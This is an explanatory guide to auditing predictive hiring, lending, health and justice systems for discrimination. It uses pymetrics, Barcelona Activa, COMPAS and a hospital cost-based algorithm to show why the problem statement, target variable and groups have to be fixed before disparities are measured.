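# Auditing a predictive system for discrimination: defining the problem, the target and the groups before measuring

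## What does a discrimination audit examine, and in what order?

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, whom to offer extra care and whom to investigate. A discrimination audit is a structured check on whether such a system treats some groups of people worse than the law or ethics allows. Institutions made this kind of decision before they had the software. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes how they represent a population as a table with one row per person, look for patterns in it, and then decide about each person as if that person will follow the pattern. It defines discrimination as the wrongful use of group membership in such a decision, where the groups have a history of unjustified bad treatment.

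A predictive system consists of a model that estimates an unknown outcome for a person and the rule or people that turn the estimate into a decision. An auditor has to examine both parts, because the decision step may prevent a biased estimate from doing harm, or may do a lot of harm with an estimate that is harmless in itself.

### One applicant's path

The screening product of pymetrics, a hiring-technology startup, illustrates the parts of a system that an audit examines, in order. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the product. An applicant plays twelve short computer games derived from psychological studies, and the software converts the gameplay into numbers called features. The code that the auditors read used 64 features.

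Before anyone applied, 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers had played the same games, and pymetrics had trained a model to tell their play from that of a comparison sample. Being a high performer at this employer is therefore the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. Each person's recorded value is their label. Performance records are an imperfect measure of the construct, the quality the employer cares about, which here is the ability to do the job well. The comparison sample is also imperfect, because it represents likely applicants and nobody knows how well its members would have done the job.

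The model scores each applicant, and the employer can adjust the two cut-offs that sort the scores into categories. Usually, applicants at or above the 70th percentile are "Highly Recommended", those from the 50th up to the 70th are "Recommended", and the rest are "Not Recommended". The employer receives the high scorers, may filter them again by résumé, and interviews some of them. Other employers show a recruiter every application next to the model's ranking and let the recruiter overrule it. In both cases, the decision that matters to the applicant comes at the end of the process, after the model has assigned the score.

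A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. People who share one value of it, or a combination of values, form a protected group. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the outcome. If 200 women and 200 men apply, and 60 of the women and 80 of the men score above the cut, the selection rates are 30% for women and 40% for men. If the auditor uses men as the reference group for comparison, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

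That figure is a reason to look further and no more than that. Barocas and colleagues hold that none of the standard statistical criteria can support a conclusive claim of fairness, and the law has its own categories:

- Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected attribute; US law calls it disparate treatment. The plainest case in a predictive system is a model that takes sex as an input and marks women down for it.
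- Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification; the nearest US term is disparate impact. A model that never receives an applicant's sex can still have this effect, often through a proxy feature, meaning an input that carries information about the protected attribute.

### The sequence

An auditor who wants a defensible answer works through seven steps.

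| Step | Question | Document | What goes wrong later without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Which decision, by whom, about whom, with what consequence? | A written account of the decision, with the unit of analysis (one job opening, one employer, all of a vendor's clients) | The auditor tests the score while the harm sits in the interview stage, or pools many employers and misses the one that rejects a group |
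| Target variable | What does the model predict, and how well does that stand in for the construct? | A definition of the label, an account of who recorded it and how, and evidence that it tracks the construct | Error rates look equal because the labels share the bias of the scores |
| Protected groups | Whom does the auditor compare with whom? | A list of groups and combinations, the reference group, and the source of the group data | A broad category averages away the disadvantage of a smaller group inside it |
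| Legal or ethical standard | What would make a disparity wrongful here? | A memo that names the standard and what it requires the auditor to show | The auditor reports a gap that no rule addresses, or overlooks one that the law forbids |
| Measurement | How large is the disparity, and how uncertain is the estimate? | An analysis plan with a date on it, then results with error margins | The verdict rests on paperwork and assurances, and nobody knows the size of the harm |
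| Test of justification | Does the disparity serve a legitimate purpose, and would another model serve it as well with less disparity? | A comparison of alternative models and rules | The operator defends an avoidable disparity as the price of accuracy |
| Report and follow-up | Who must change what, and by when? | A report, a remedy plan and a date for measuring again | The operator swaps the model, or does nothing, and the findings go stale |

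### Why measurement waits

The first three steps come before any calculation because each of them changes the numbers. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, the women's impact ratio at the score is 0.75. If the recruiter then interviews 30 of the women who passed and 30 of the men who passed, both selection rates at the interview are 15% and the ratio is 1.0. The result also changes if the audit keeps the score as the decision but divides the groups by age. If 40 of 100 younger women and 20 of 100 older women pass, while men pass at 40% at every age, the ratio is 1.0 for the younger women and 0.5 for the older. All of these ratios are correct, but they describe different decisions or different groups.

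The target variable's effect is harder to see. It shapes the scores and also determines what counts as a mistake, since an error rate measures how often prediction and label disagree. If the mark of a good hire changes from "high sales" to "still employed after two years", the system is wrong about different people, even if every score stays the same.

A second reason to define the groups and test population before measuring is that an auditor who chooses them after seeing the results can choose the ones that please whoever is paying. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much such choices can change a fairness score. They built 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, each from a different combination of design choices. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing it, varying whether they compared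 racial groups separately or the white majority with everyone else, whether they left out certain groups, and whether they tested on everybody or on a subset such as one county or citizens only. Their fairness score runs from 0, for equal error rates, to 1. For 94.51% of the models, it varied by at least 0.9 across the evaluations. One model of middling variability scored 0.638 under the default evaluation and 0 under another.

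The swings are probably larger than most auditors would see. When groups stay separate, the score is the widest gap between any two of them, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people could make the result extreme. An audit of two large groups would likely be steadier. Still, writing down and dating the three choices before computing anything is a remedy that takes very little effort.

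Writing down a good definition of the problem, the target variable and the groups is harder than it sounds. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, gave 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine-learning course, a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm. Teams then had half an hour to describe a predictive task and the harm it might do. The organ transplant team did not settle on a target variable, as some students described the task as deciding who should get an organ and others as predicting who would. The housing team named price discrepancies as the harm but did not specify the groups, that is, who suffers from the discrepancies and in comparison with whom. This was one class under time pressure, and working auditors may do better.

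Auditors may need to return to an earlier step, because measurement often exposes a bad choice. An unexplained gap may lead them to re-examine the target, as happened with a health-care model that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Group data may also be incomplete. Pymetrics told its auditors that over 75% of players fill in its optional demographic survey, so the group is unknown for up to a quarter of them. Operators also update their systems during an audit. Revising an earlier choice is legitimate if the auditor keeps the first version, gives the reason for the change and reports the figures under both versions. Outsiders need that record to tell a correction from a change made to get a more convenient result.

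### How published procedures compare

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known procedure for internal audits, which also puts testing late. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment and hardly examine the system. During mapping, they chart the people involved and start a list of possible failures. They run tests only after collecting the documentation on the data and the model. At the end of reflection, they produce a plan for repairs and a summary report.

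The procedure tests a system against the company's own declared principles, but a discrimination audit needs an external legal or ethical standard. It has no separate stage for choosing the target variable or the groups, and it doesn't specify how close to parity the results must be. Its two worked examples, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening child abuse reports, are hypothetical.

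Black and colleagues work backwards. Their auditor starts with a model that has an undesirable disparity and looks for the choice that produced it, searching seven stages of development that run from the first assessment of whether to build a model to monitoring after launch. The auditor changes a suspect choice, measures again and repeats. The stage they call problem formulation covers the target, the inputs and the people about whom the model makes predictions, so it overlaps heavily with the first two steps in the table. Little research addresses this stage. Of about 1,000 papers on fairness that they reviewed, some 300 dealt with a specific stage, and most of the effort went into statistical modelling. Their approach suits diagnosis and repair, but it assumes that somebody has already decided what to measure and for whom.

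*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three, involves almost no measurement. It borrows from safety engineering, where analysts list the conditions that could lead to an accident before one happens. In step A, analysts model the whole process, both human and technical. In step B they list the points where unfairness could enter, in step C they rate each by impact and likelihood, and in step D they assign a countermeasure to each.

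In a hypothetical recruitment example with an automated prescreener and a human recruiter, three analysts found eight hazards, including the recruiter's overreliance on the ranking. The researchers then applied the method to real hiring at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a university school with about 150. They reconstructed each workflow from interviews and had the organisation's staff correct it before the analysis began, which is good practice for any problem statement. But the ratings rest on the judgement of two analysts, and nobody has yet tested their reliability. An auditor can use a hazard list to decide where to measure, but not to determine whether one group in fact fares worse.

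### Who audits, and with what access

Access mostly determines how many of the seven steps an auditor can carry out. Practitioners often sort audits into first-, second- and third-party by the auditor's relationship with the company. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) rightly treats access as a separate dimension, because an independent certifier may see everything, while a journalist, who is also a third party, may see only what a customer sees.

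Internal auditors work for the organisation that builds or runs the system. Before launch, they can read the code, training data and design documents, and question the engineers. But they also share their employer's interests. For example, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked their critique of large language models.

Wilson and colleagues introduced the term "cooperative audit" for an audit in which a company gives outsiders privileged access. At pymetrics, the auditors examined source code, documentation and data. They confirmed that the company kept its promise to deploy only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both cut-offs. The audit covered only that promise, so it did not examine the target variable or ask whether the games measure anyone's ability to do the job. Four of the paper's eight authors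 worked for pymetrics, though the auditors state that the company did not alter the methods or results.

External auditors have no privileged access, so they work from a system's outputs, public records, court-ordered disclosures or data that individuals donate. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* presupposes a cooperative organisation. The 2026 audit was conducted from outside with only part of the platform's code, and it produced a list of points where the auditors could go no further but an insider would have asked an engineer.

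Poor data can also reverse an audit's finding. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. The model's true flagging rate was about seven percentage points higher for Black parolees than for white parolees. The gap appeared reversed in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500. Such reversals were highly unlikely when the disparity was large, so the risk applies mainly to moderate disparities.

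Regulatory auditors are public bodies that may have the legal power to demand access that external auditors can only request, which would let them combine independence with deep access. However, Zaccour and colleagues observe that data protection authorities may lack the resources for such audits and typically choose other forms of investigation. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud-detection model for childcare allowances in 2021, it could not see the inputs or query the model. It had only tables of the model's past correct and incorrect decisions by gender, but these still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

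## What must the problem statement settle?

An audit starts with the problem statement, whatever access the auditor has. Half a page is often enough. The hard part is choosing one of the many questions the auditor could answer with the same data.

Take the pymetrics screening games again. "Is the tool biased?" has no single answer, because the question could concern the code, the scores or the interviews, one client or all of them, this year's model or an earlier one. A usable statement for the same tool would read roughly like this:

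> Between December 2018 and December 2022, employers used pymetrics recommendations to decide which applicants to consider further. For each position, among applicants who finished the games and stated their race, did the model recommend any racial group at less than four-fifths the rate of the group with the highest rate? The suspected harm is that members of the less recommended group lost their chance of an interview.

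Two auditors working from that paragraph would compute nearly the same figures, because it leaves them few choices to make.

| Item | What to write down | For the pymetrics games |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and decision-maker | The act that changes someone's situation, and who could act differently | The employer's choice of whom to consider further |
| People exposed | Everyone the decision affects, including those who never reach the system | Applicants who finish the games, and also those who give up or never hear of the vacancy |
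| Benefit or burden | Whether a positive prediction helps or hurts the person | A benefit |
| Stage | The point in the process at which the auditor counts outcomes | The recommendation, before any résumé filter or interview |
| Unit of analysis | The level at which the auditor compares outcomes | One position |
| Period | The dates of the decisions | December 2018 to December 2022 |
| Suspected harm | Who loses what | Members of a racial group lose the chance of an interview |

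The problem statement must first settle which decision is being audited, because one prediction can inform several decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes eight systems, including one that the lender Upstart uses to estimate creditworthiness. Upstart uses the estimate both to decide whether to offer a loan and to set the interest rate. If two groups got loans equally often but one paid higher rates, an audit of approvals alone would miss the difference.

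The problem statement must cover everyone exposed to the system, including people it never scores. An applicant who gives up halfway through the assessment games has no score in the vendor's table, so any ratio of recommendation rates calculated from that table leaves them out. The statement must also say whether the system's output is a benefit or a burden, because a low rate of job recommendations hurts a group, as does a high rate of fraud investigations.

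Auditors sometimes have to investigate before they can name the suspected harm. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) summarises seven audit stages from Ojewale and colleagues, who put the discovery of harms first, partly because outsiders can't always tell that there is an AI system to examine.

### Two audits of one vendor

Wilson and colleagues worked from an unusually explicit statement. Northeastern University and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020 that set the scope before the work began, and the auditors put five questions to the system:

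- Does the code correctly test each model against the four-fifths rule, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups?
- Do the models take demographic data as an input?
- Could corrupted or deliberately biased training data get past the test?
- Do human checks stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing an unfair model?
- Do assumptions made while cleaning the data undermine the test?

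The auditors passed pymetrics with qualifications. They confirmed that the code did what pymetrics had promised and found that the models took no demographic inputs. When they manipulated the training data, the code flagged every biased model that resulted. The software allowed a data scientist to upload an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable protection. Some groups had more missing game data than others, but changing the method for filling the gaps made no real difference to whether the model passed.

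The audit's limits matter as much as its verdict. By agreement, the auditors did not question the four-fifths rule or look at combinations of race and gender. They also left out pymetrics's yearly re-tests of models already in use. The test they verified runs before launch on a reference pool of typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their gender and race, with every group equally represented. The auditors pointed out that they could not directly check whether this pool resembles the people who apply for a particular job. The 2021 audit therefore covered whether a new model passes on the vendor's reference pool, but not how the real applicants for each job had fared.

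Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) addressed that second question in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company request the removal of confidential information within 30 days, but not veto the findings. They reasoned that no employer could read every application, since a position drew 2,404 on average, so they counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and a lower one as a likely rejection.

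The system looks fine when all the positions are pooled. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics published a similarly reassuring pooled analysis in 2023.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Two invented positions with 100 male and 100 female applicants each are enough to show the mechanism.

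| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Position B | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 2.00 |
| Both pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The model for job A recommends women at half the rate of men, and the model for job B does the reverse. The two disparities cancel out in the total, but a woman who wanted job A gains nothing from other women being recommended for job B.

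Pooling can also create a disparity that no single model produces. Suppose the model for position C recommends 20% of applicants and the model for position D recommends 60%, each at the same rate for men and women. If 150 women and 50 men apply for C, while 50 women and 150 men apply for D, the pooled rates are 30% for women and 50% for men. The pooled impact ratio is 0.60, although the ratio is 1.0 at each position. The pooled ratio may be a good reason to ask why most of the women apply for the more selective job, but it isn't evidence against either model.

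Aggregating the pymetrics records had hidden disparities. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio, relative to the most recommended group, was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to be explained by chance.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
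|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction that holds the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. If the models at the flagged positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most recommended one, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

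Even pooling the positions within occupations hid most of this. Bommasani and colleagues found ratios below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where the ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

There is a persuasive case that regulators and auditors should measure adverse impact position by position, because people apply for a particular job and the employer offering it can change how it selects. US guidelines already apply the four-fifths rule to each job, although official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let a vendor merge the data of many employers.

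Testing each position separately leaves out small positions. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough applicants with a recorded race for the test of Black applicants' outcomes, so more than half could not be tested. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted for this reason. Pooling the positions that share a model would partly solve the problem, since pymetrics ran 555 models for all 1,746 positions. This would enlarge the samples without mixing different selection rules, though it could still hide a difference between two employers' applicants. An audit loses nothing by reporting the pooled figure next to the finer ones.

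The 2021 auditors also examined single models rather than pooling, so pooling doesn't explain why they passed pymetrics. The explanation is probably the population, since a model can satisfy the rule on a balanced reference pool and break it on the people who actually apply to one warehouse or one bank. The two studies also used different cut-offs. Both findings can be correct, and readers need the problem statements to see why.

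Only about 40% of the applicants behind the 2026 figures had stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whom the employers hired, how good the applicants were, whether the games predict performance, or whether a less discriminatory model was available. Adverse impact of this kind can be enough to open an investigation in the United States, but it does not establish that an employer broke the law.

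### Following the applicant

Comparing positions does not show what happens to one person who applies to several of them. Pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened for more than one company, so rejection by one employer could automatically lead to rejection by the next. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where a person gets no recommendation anywhere. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. At every number of applications, the rate was higher than it would be if the decisions were independent.

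Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large US companies. In a reanalysis of that experiment, done for comparison, the employers' responses looked independent.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on race. Of the 3.4 million applicants, 84% applied only once and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% amounts to about 20 people. Some applicants may also be less suited to most of the jobs, which would make their rejections agree even if every employer had its own system. The fictitious résumés can't rule this out, because the experimenters designed them to be about equally appealing. Still, an auditor who suspects that a vendor is shutting the same people out of a whole labour market needs to use the applicant as the unit of analysis and get data from more than one employer.

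### Where the system begins and ends

A problem statement also sets the scope of the audit. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) set an unusually wide scope for auditing the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The data were about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst translates the requirements into filters and keywords and runs a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a set of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these, and the employer interviews and decides.

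Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pattern looks different in shortlisting rates by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
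| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

At shortlisting, women did as well as men in the worst-paid and part-time jobs and worse everywhere else. In real estate and architecture, they were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlist. Before shortlisting, women were also matched to lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary of these vacancies was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and it was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors.

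Adults aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but there were none among the candidates at any stage. An audit based only on the platform's records would miss this group because it has no rows in the data. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with an official labour force survey, and a problem statement should name an outside benchmark of that kind wherever one exists. The cause of the gap is unknown. Older people may not have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset while cleaning it.

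Galdón-Clavell presents the case as proof that auditing the automated component alone is not enough, which is partly right. An auditor has to look at the whole process to find the missing over-55s and the narrowing between match and shortlist. But the gaps by salary and contract type appeared when the shortlisting figures were split more finely, so an audit of that stage alone could also have found them.

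The period mattered too, since an auditor using only 2017 data could have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only 2022 data. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and under 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from roughly 18% to 9%, so the smaller gap may reflect tougher competition for places more than fairer treatment.

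Galdón-Clavell's audit could not find the source of the gaps. TalentClue allows users to filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether analysts used those filters, which keywords they chose or which profiles the search left out. The platform's ranking method was a trade secret, even from the agency. The audit therefore could not separate the platform's effect from the analysts' choices or the make-up of the candidate pool. It also had no data on skills or experience, so some of the difference may reflect qualifications. Gender was missing from 24% of the records. Even the reassuring totals are somewhat suspect, because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist.

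An auditor who draws a wide boundary can learn whether a process as a whole disadvantages a group. To say who should fix what, the auditor also needs a record from each stage, and the problem statement is the place to list which of these exist.

### Does the decision call for a prediction?

The auditor has so far assumed that somebody should be making the prediction, which Wang and colleagues dispute for a large class of systems. They call these systems "predictive optimization", meaning machine learning that predicts a future outcome for an individual and thereby guides a decision about that individual. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions is using predictive optimization. A college that admits everyone above a set test score is not, nor is one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

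They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones, including the court risk score COMPAS and the hiring platform HireVue. Against each they set seven objections:

- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision;
- the recorded target differs from what the decision-maker cares about;
- the training data come from a different population;
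- social outcomes are hard to predict;
- technical repairs do not remove the causes of group disparities;
- people have no workable way to contest a result;
- people change their behaviour to suit the score.

They report at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations, but "partial" can mean evidence from a related system or their own reasoning. All seven entries for the life insurance model are of this kind.

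The problem statement should address the first objection. A school may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if the reason is that the family is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't help. The prediction identifies who is at risk, but not whom the school can help. In other cases, the decision changes the outcome. If a court sets a higher bail amount because a defendant looks risky, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

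Kleinberg and colleagues took the opposing view in 2015, arguing that many policy problems need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, not what causes rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found a single real policy problem of this type. That seems too strong for hiring. An employer wants to know who would do the job well if hired, which is closer to the umbrella case than to the dropout programme, where the school needs to know which students' outcomes it can change. Their objection is strongest where the decision is meant to help or reform the person.

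Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before deploying it, and they offer 27 questions for that purpose. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they call the whole category "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they say it fails "on its own terms".

Recht (2025) quotes them in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* and counters with a century of comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgement. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men before the Illinois parole board by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors. His method did about as well as the better of two prison psychiatrists on each type of prediction and, unlike the psychiatrists, produced a prediction for every man. A review of 136 such comparisons, published in 2000, found the mechanical method clearly better in 46%,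 about equal in 48% and clearly worse in under 6%.

This is a strong reply to one of the seven objections. If social outcomes are hard to predict, they are hard for people to predict too, so handing the decision back to a judge or a recruiter will not make it more accurate. But Recht argues only that statistical rules beat human judgment, almost by definition, once everyone agrees to a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and a score that averages over many cases. That comparison does not test whether the outcome on the list is the right one, or whether acting on the prediction helps anybody.

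*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) supports the opposite criticism. It argues that legitimacy comes before fairness, because it concerns whether a system should have power over people at all, and that critics of automated decisions use the concept without developing it. This is true of Wang and colleagues, who adopt no particular theory of legitimacy and ask only that a system meet its stated goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A fuller theory could well demand more of developers. Under such a theory, it might be wrong for a private vendor to shape a court's decisions through a risk score, even if the score is accurate and even-handed.

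Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, turn the dispute into something a public agency can calculate. Their agency wants to find the people in greatest need and can screen only part of the population. It can improve its predictions or screen more people, and they compare the two by a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = (gain from screening slightly more people) ÷ (gain from predicting slightly better)

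An agency can compare expanding screening with improving prediction by dividing the gain from the first by the gain from the second, where the gain is the increase in the share of the neediest people it finds. It should expand screening whenever this ratio is greater than the cost of extra screening divided by the cost of better prediction. In a simple statistical model, the ratio is at least 1 if the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency can screen no more people than the number it is looking for. Most current systems reportedly explain about 20%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern.

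The calculation assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but false for a fraud investigation, so whether an agency may use the result depends on whether the problem statement lists the screening as a benefit or a burden.

The pymetrics records are also relevant to a distinction Wang and colleagues make between hiring and pre-trial detention. They would scrutinise hiring less strictly, since a rejected applicant can go to another company that uses different criteria. The applicant has less of a second chance when several employers share a model, so an auditor should check how many other employers use the vendor before describing the applicant as free to go elsewhere.

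In light of this debate, an auditor's problem statement should also record what the decision-maker will do differently because of the prediction and how it would decide without one. The alternative might be a recruiter reading résumés, a fixed rule, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which Wang and colleagues suggest for scarce places. Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions of this sort in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, so that developers record their reasons for treating a task as a prediction problem. If the operator cannot name an action that the prediction improves, the auditor can report that before computing any impact ratios.

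## Is the system predicting the right thing?

Staff who use a predictive system every day may not know what it predicts. They may say it finds "risk", "quality" or "fit", and the auditor has to keep asking until somebody names the database column it predicts. The auditor can then compare that column with what the decision-maker cares about.

### Construct, target variable and label

Courts use the COMPAS risk score because they care about the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, which is the construct. The COMPAS documentation defines the target as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years, and each defendant's label is whether the records show such an arrest. The target leaves out every crime that did not lead to an arrest and includes arrests of people who did nothing. A label can also be wrong about whether the defendant was arrested, for example if a clerk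 files an arrest under another person's name.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and the way people measure it. Their simplest example is height:

recorded height = true height + error

Errors made with a decent ruler are as often positive as negative, so they cancel out over many measurements. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. The recorded gap between the sexes is therefore larger than the true gap, and collecting more profiles won't correct this. A discrimination audit should look for errors that differ between groups.

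An error can come from something as mundane as how a system divides up the calendar. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over a rolling month that started with the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits.

### How the choice of target creates a disparity

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) showed that the target an employer chooses can determine whether a hiring model disadvantages a protected group. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) summarises the three ways this happens.

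The target may be more common in some groups than in others. A warehouse that defines a good worker as one who accepts night shifts will probably select fewer people who look after small children, and so fewer women, even if its shift records are perfectly accurate. The employer may have a sound reason for this target. Or it may have chosen the target because it screens out women, or overlooked another one that would serve the business equally well with less disparity.

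The measure of the target may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Arrests are a biased record of crime, and supervisors' ratings can be a biased record of performance. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, warned the US employment regulator about employers who have rated disabled workers below equally good colleagues. A system trained on those ratings as if they were accurate learns to score similar applicants lower.

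The target may also be harder to predict for some groups. Many employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's college, though it is a weak indicator of job skills. Barocas and Selbst point out that members of some protected groups graduate from well-known colleges at lower rates, so college reputation is a poor way to identify the skilled people among them. A model that uses it makes more mistakes about these groups even if every label is correct.

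An auditor needs to know whether a group is hard to predict or the labels are biased, because the remedies conflict. More detailed inputs help when a group is hard to predict, but if the labels are biased, they may only help the model reproduce the bias more accurately.

Biased labels are also the hardest of these faults to detect, because developers normally test a model on records set aside from the same source. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit a crime. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 60 of the offenders there, but only 20 in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will flag everyone who was arrested, and a test against the arrest records will show no errors. Yet the model will miss 40 offenders in the first district and 80 in the second, and the first will appear to have three times as many offenders.

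To check the labels, the auditor needs a second measurement from a different process, such as a survey that asks residents about crimes they have suffered. Splitting the records at random into training and test data doesn't help, nor does collecting ten times as many, because all the records come from the same patrols. Passi and Barocas conclude that if training and test data share the same mislabelling, nobody can know when the model is wrong.

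### From lead quality to a credit score above 500

Targets often result from a series of practical compromises that nobody reviews as a whole. Passi and Barocas documented one such series at a large US e-commerce company, where one of them worked on the data science team for six months in 2017. The fieldwork included more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary of the company, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit scores or short credit histories, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager asked the data scientists to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

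| What the team wanted to know | What it used instead | Reason for the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a good lead? | Would this dealer be able to finance this person? | Staff disagreed about quality but accepted that a good lead brings the dealer business |
| Would this dealer finance this person? | What has this dealer decided in the past? | Past approvals would show each dealer's preferences |
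| What has this dealer decided? | What is the person's credit score range? | Few dealers shared their approvals, while CarCorp had score ranges for about a tenth of its leads |
| What is the credit score range? | Is the score above 500? | CarCorp's sources used overlapping ranges, and market analysis and word of mouth suggested that dealers rarely went below 500 |

The project then failed because many leads fell in the range from 476 to 525, which straddles the threshold, and the models could sort them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but could not tell in advance whether it would be useful, and the company halted the project two months later.

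The substitutions changed who would benefit. A model that matched people to dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The threshold of 500 would have made that prejudice matter less, but people below the threshold might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealer would have financed them. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. The staff never discussed which was fairer, because they chose based on cost and the available data.

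CarCorp never used the model, so the case shows how a target can change but not how large any disparity would be. It also gives auditors good reason to ask a development team which targets it considered and why it dropped the earlier ones, since the final documentation may mention only the last.

### Health needs and health costs

The best-known measurement of label choice bias comes from a commercial program that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later health, a combination outsiders almost never get. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

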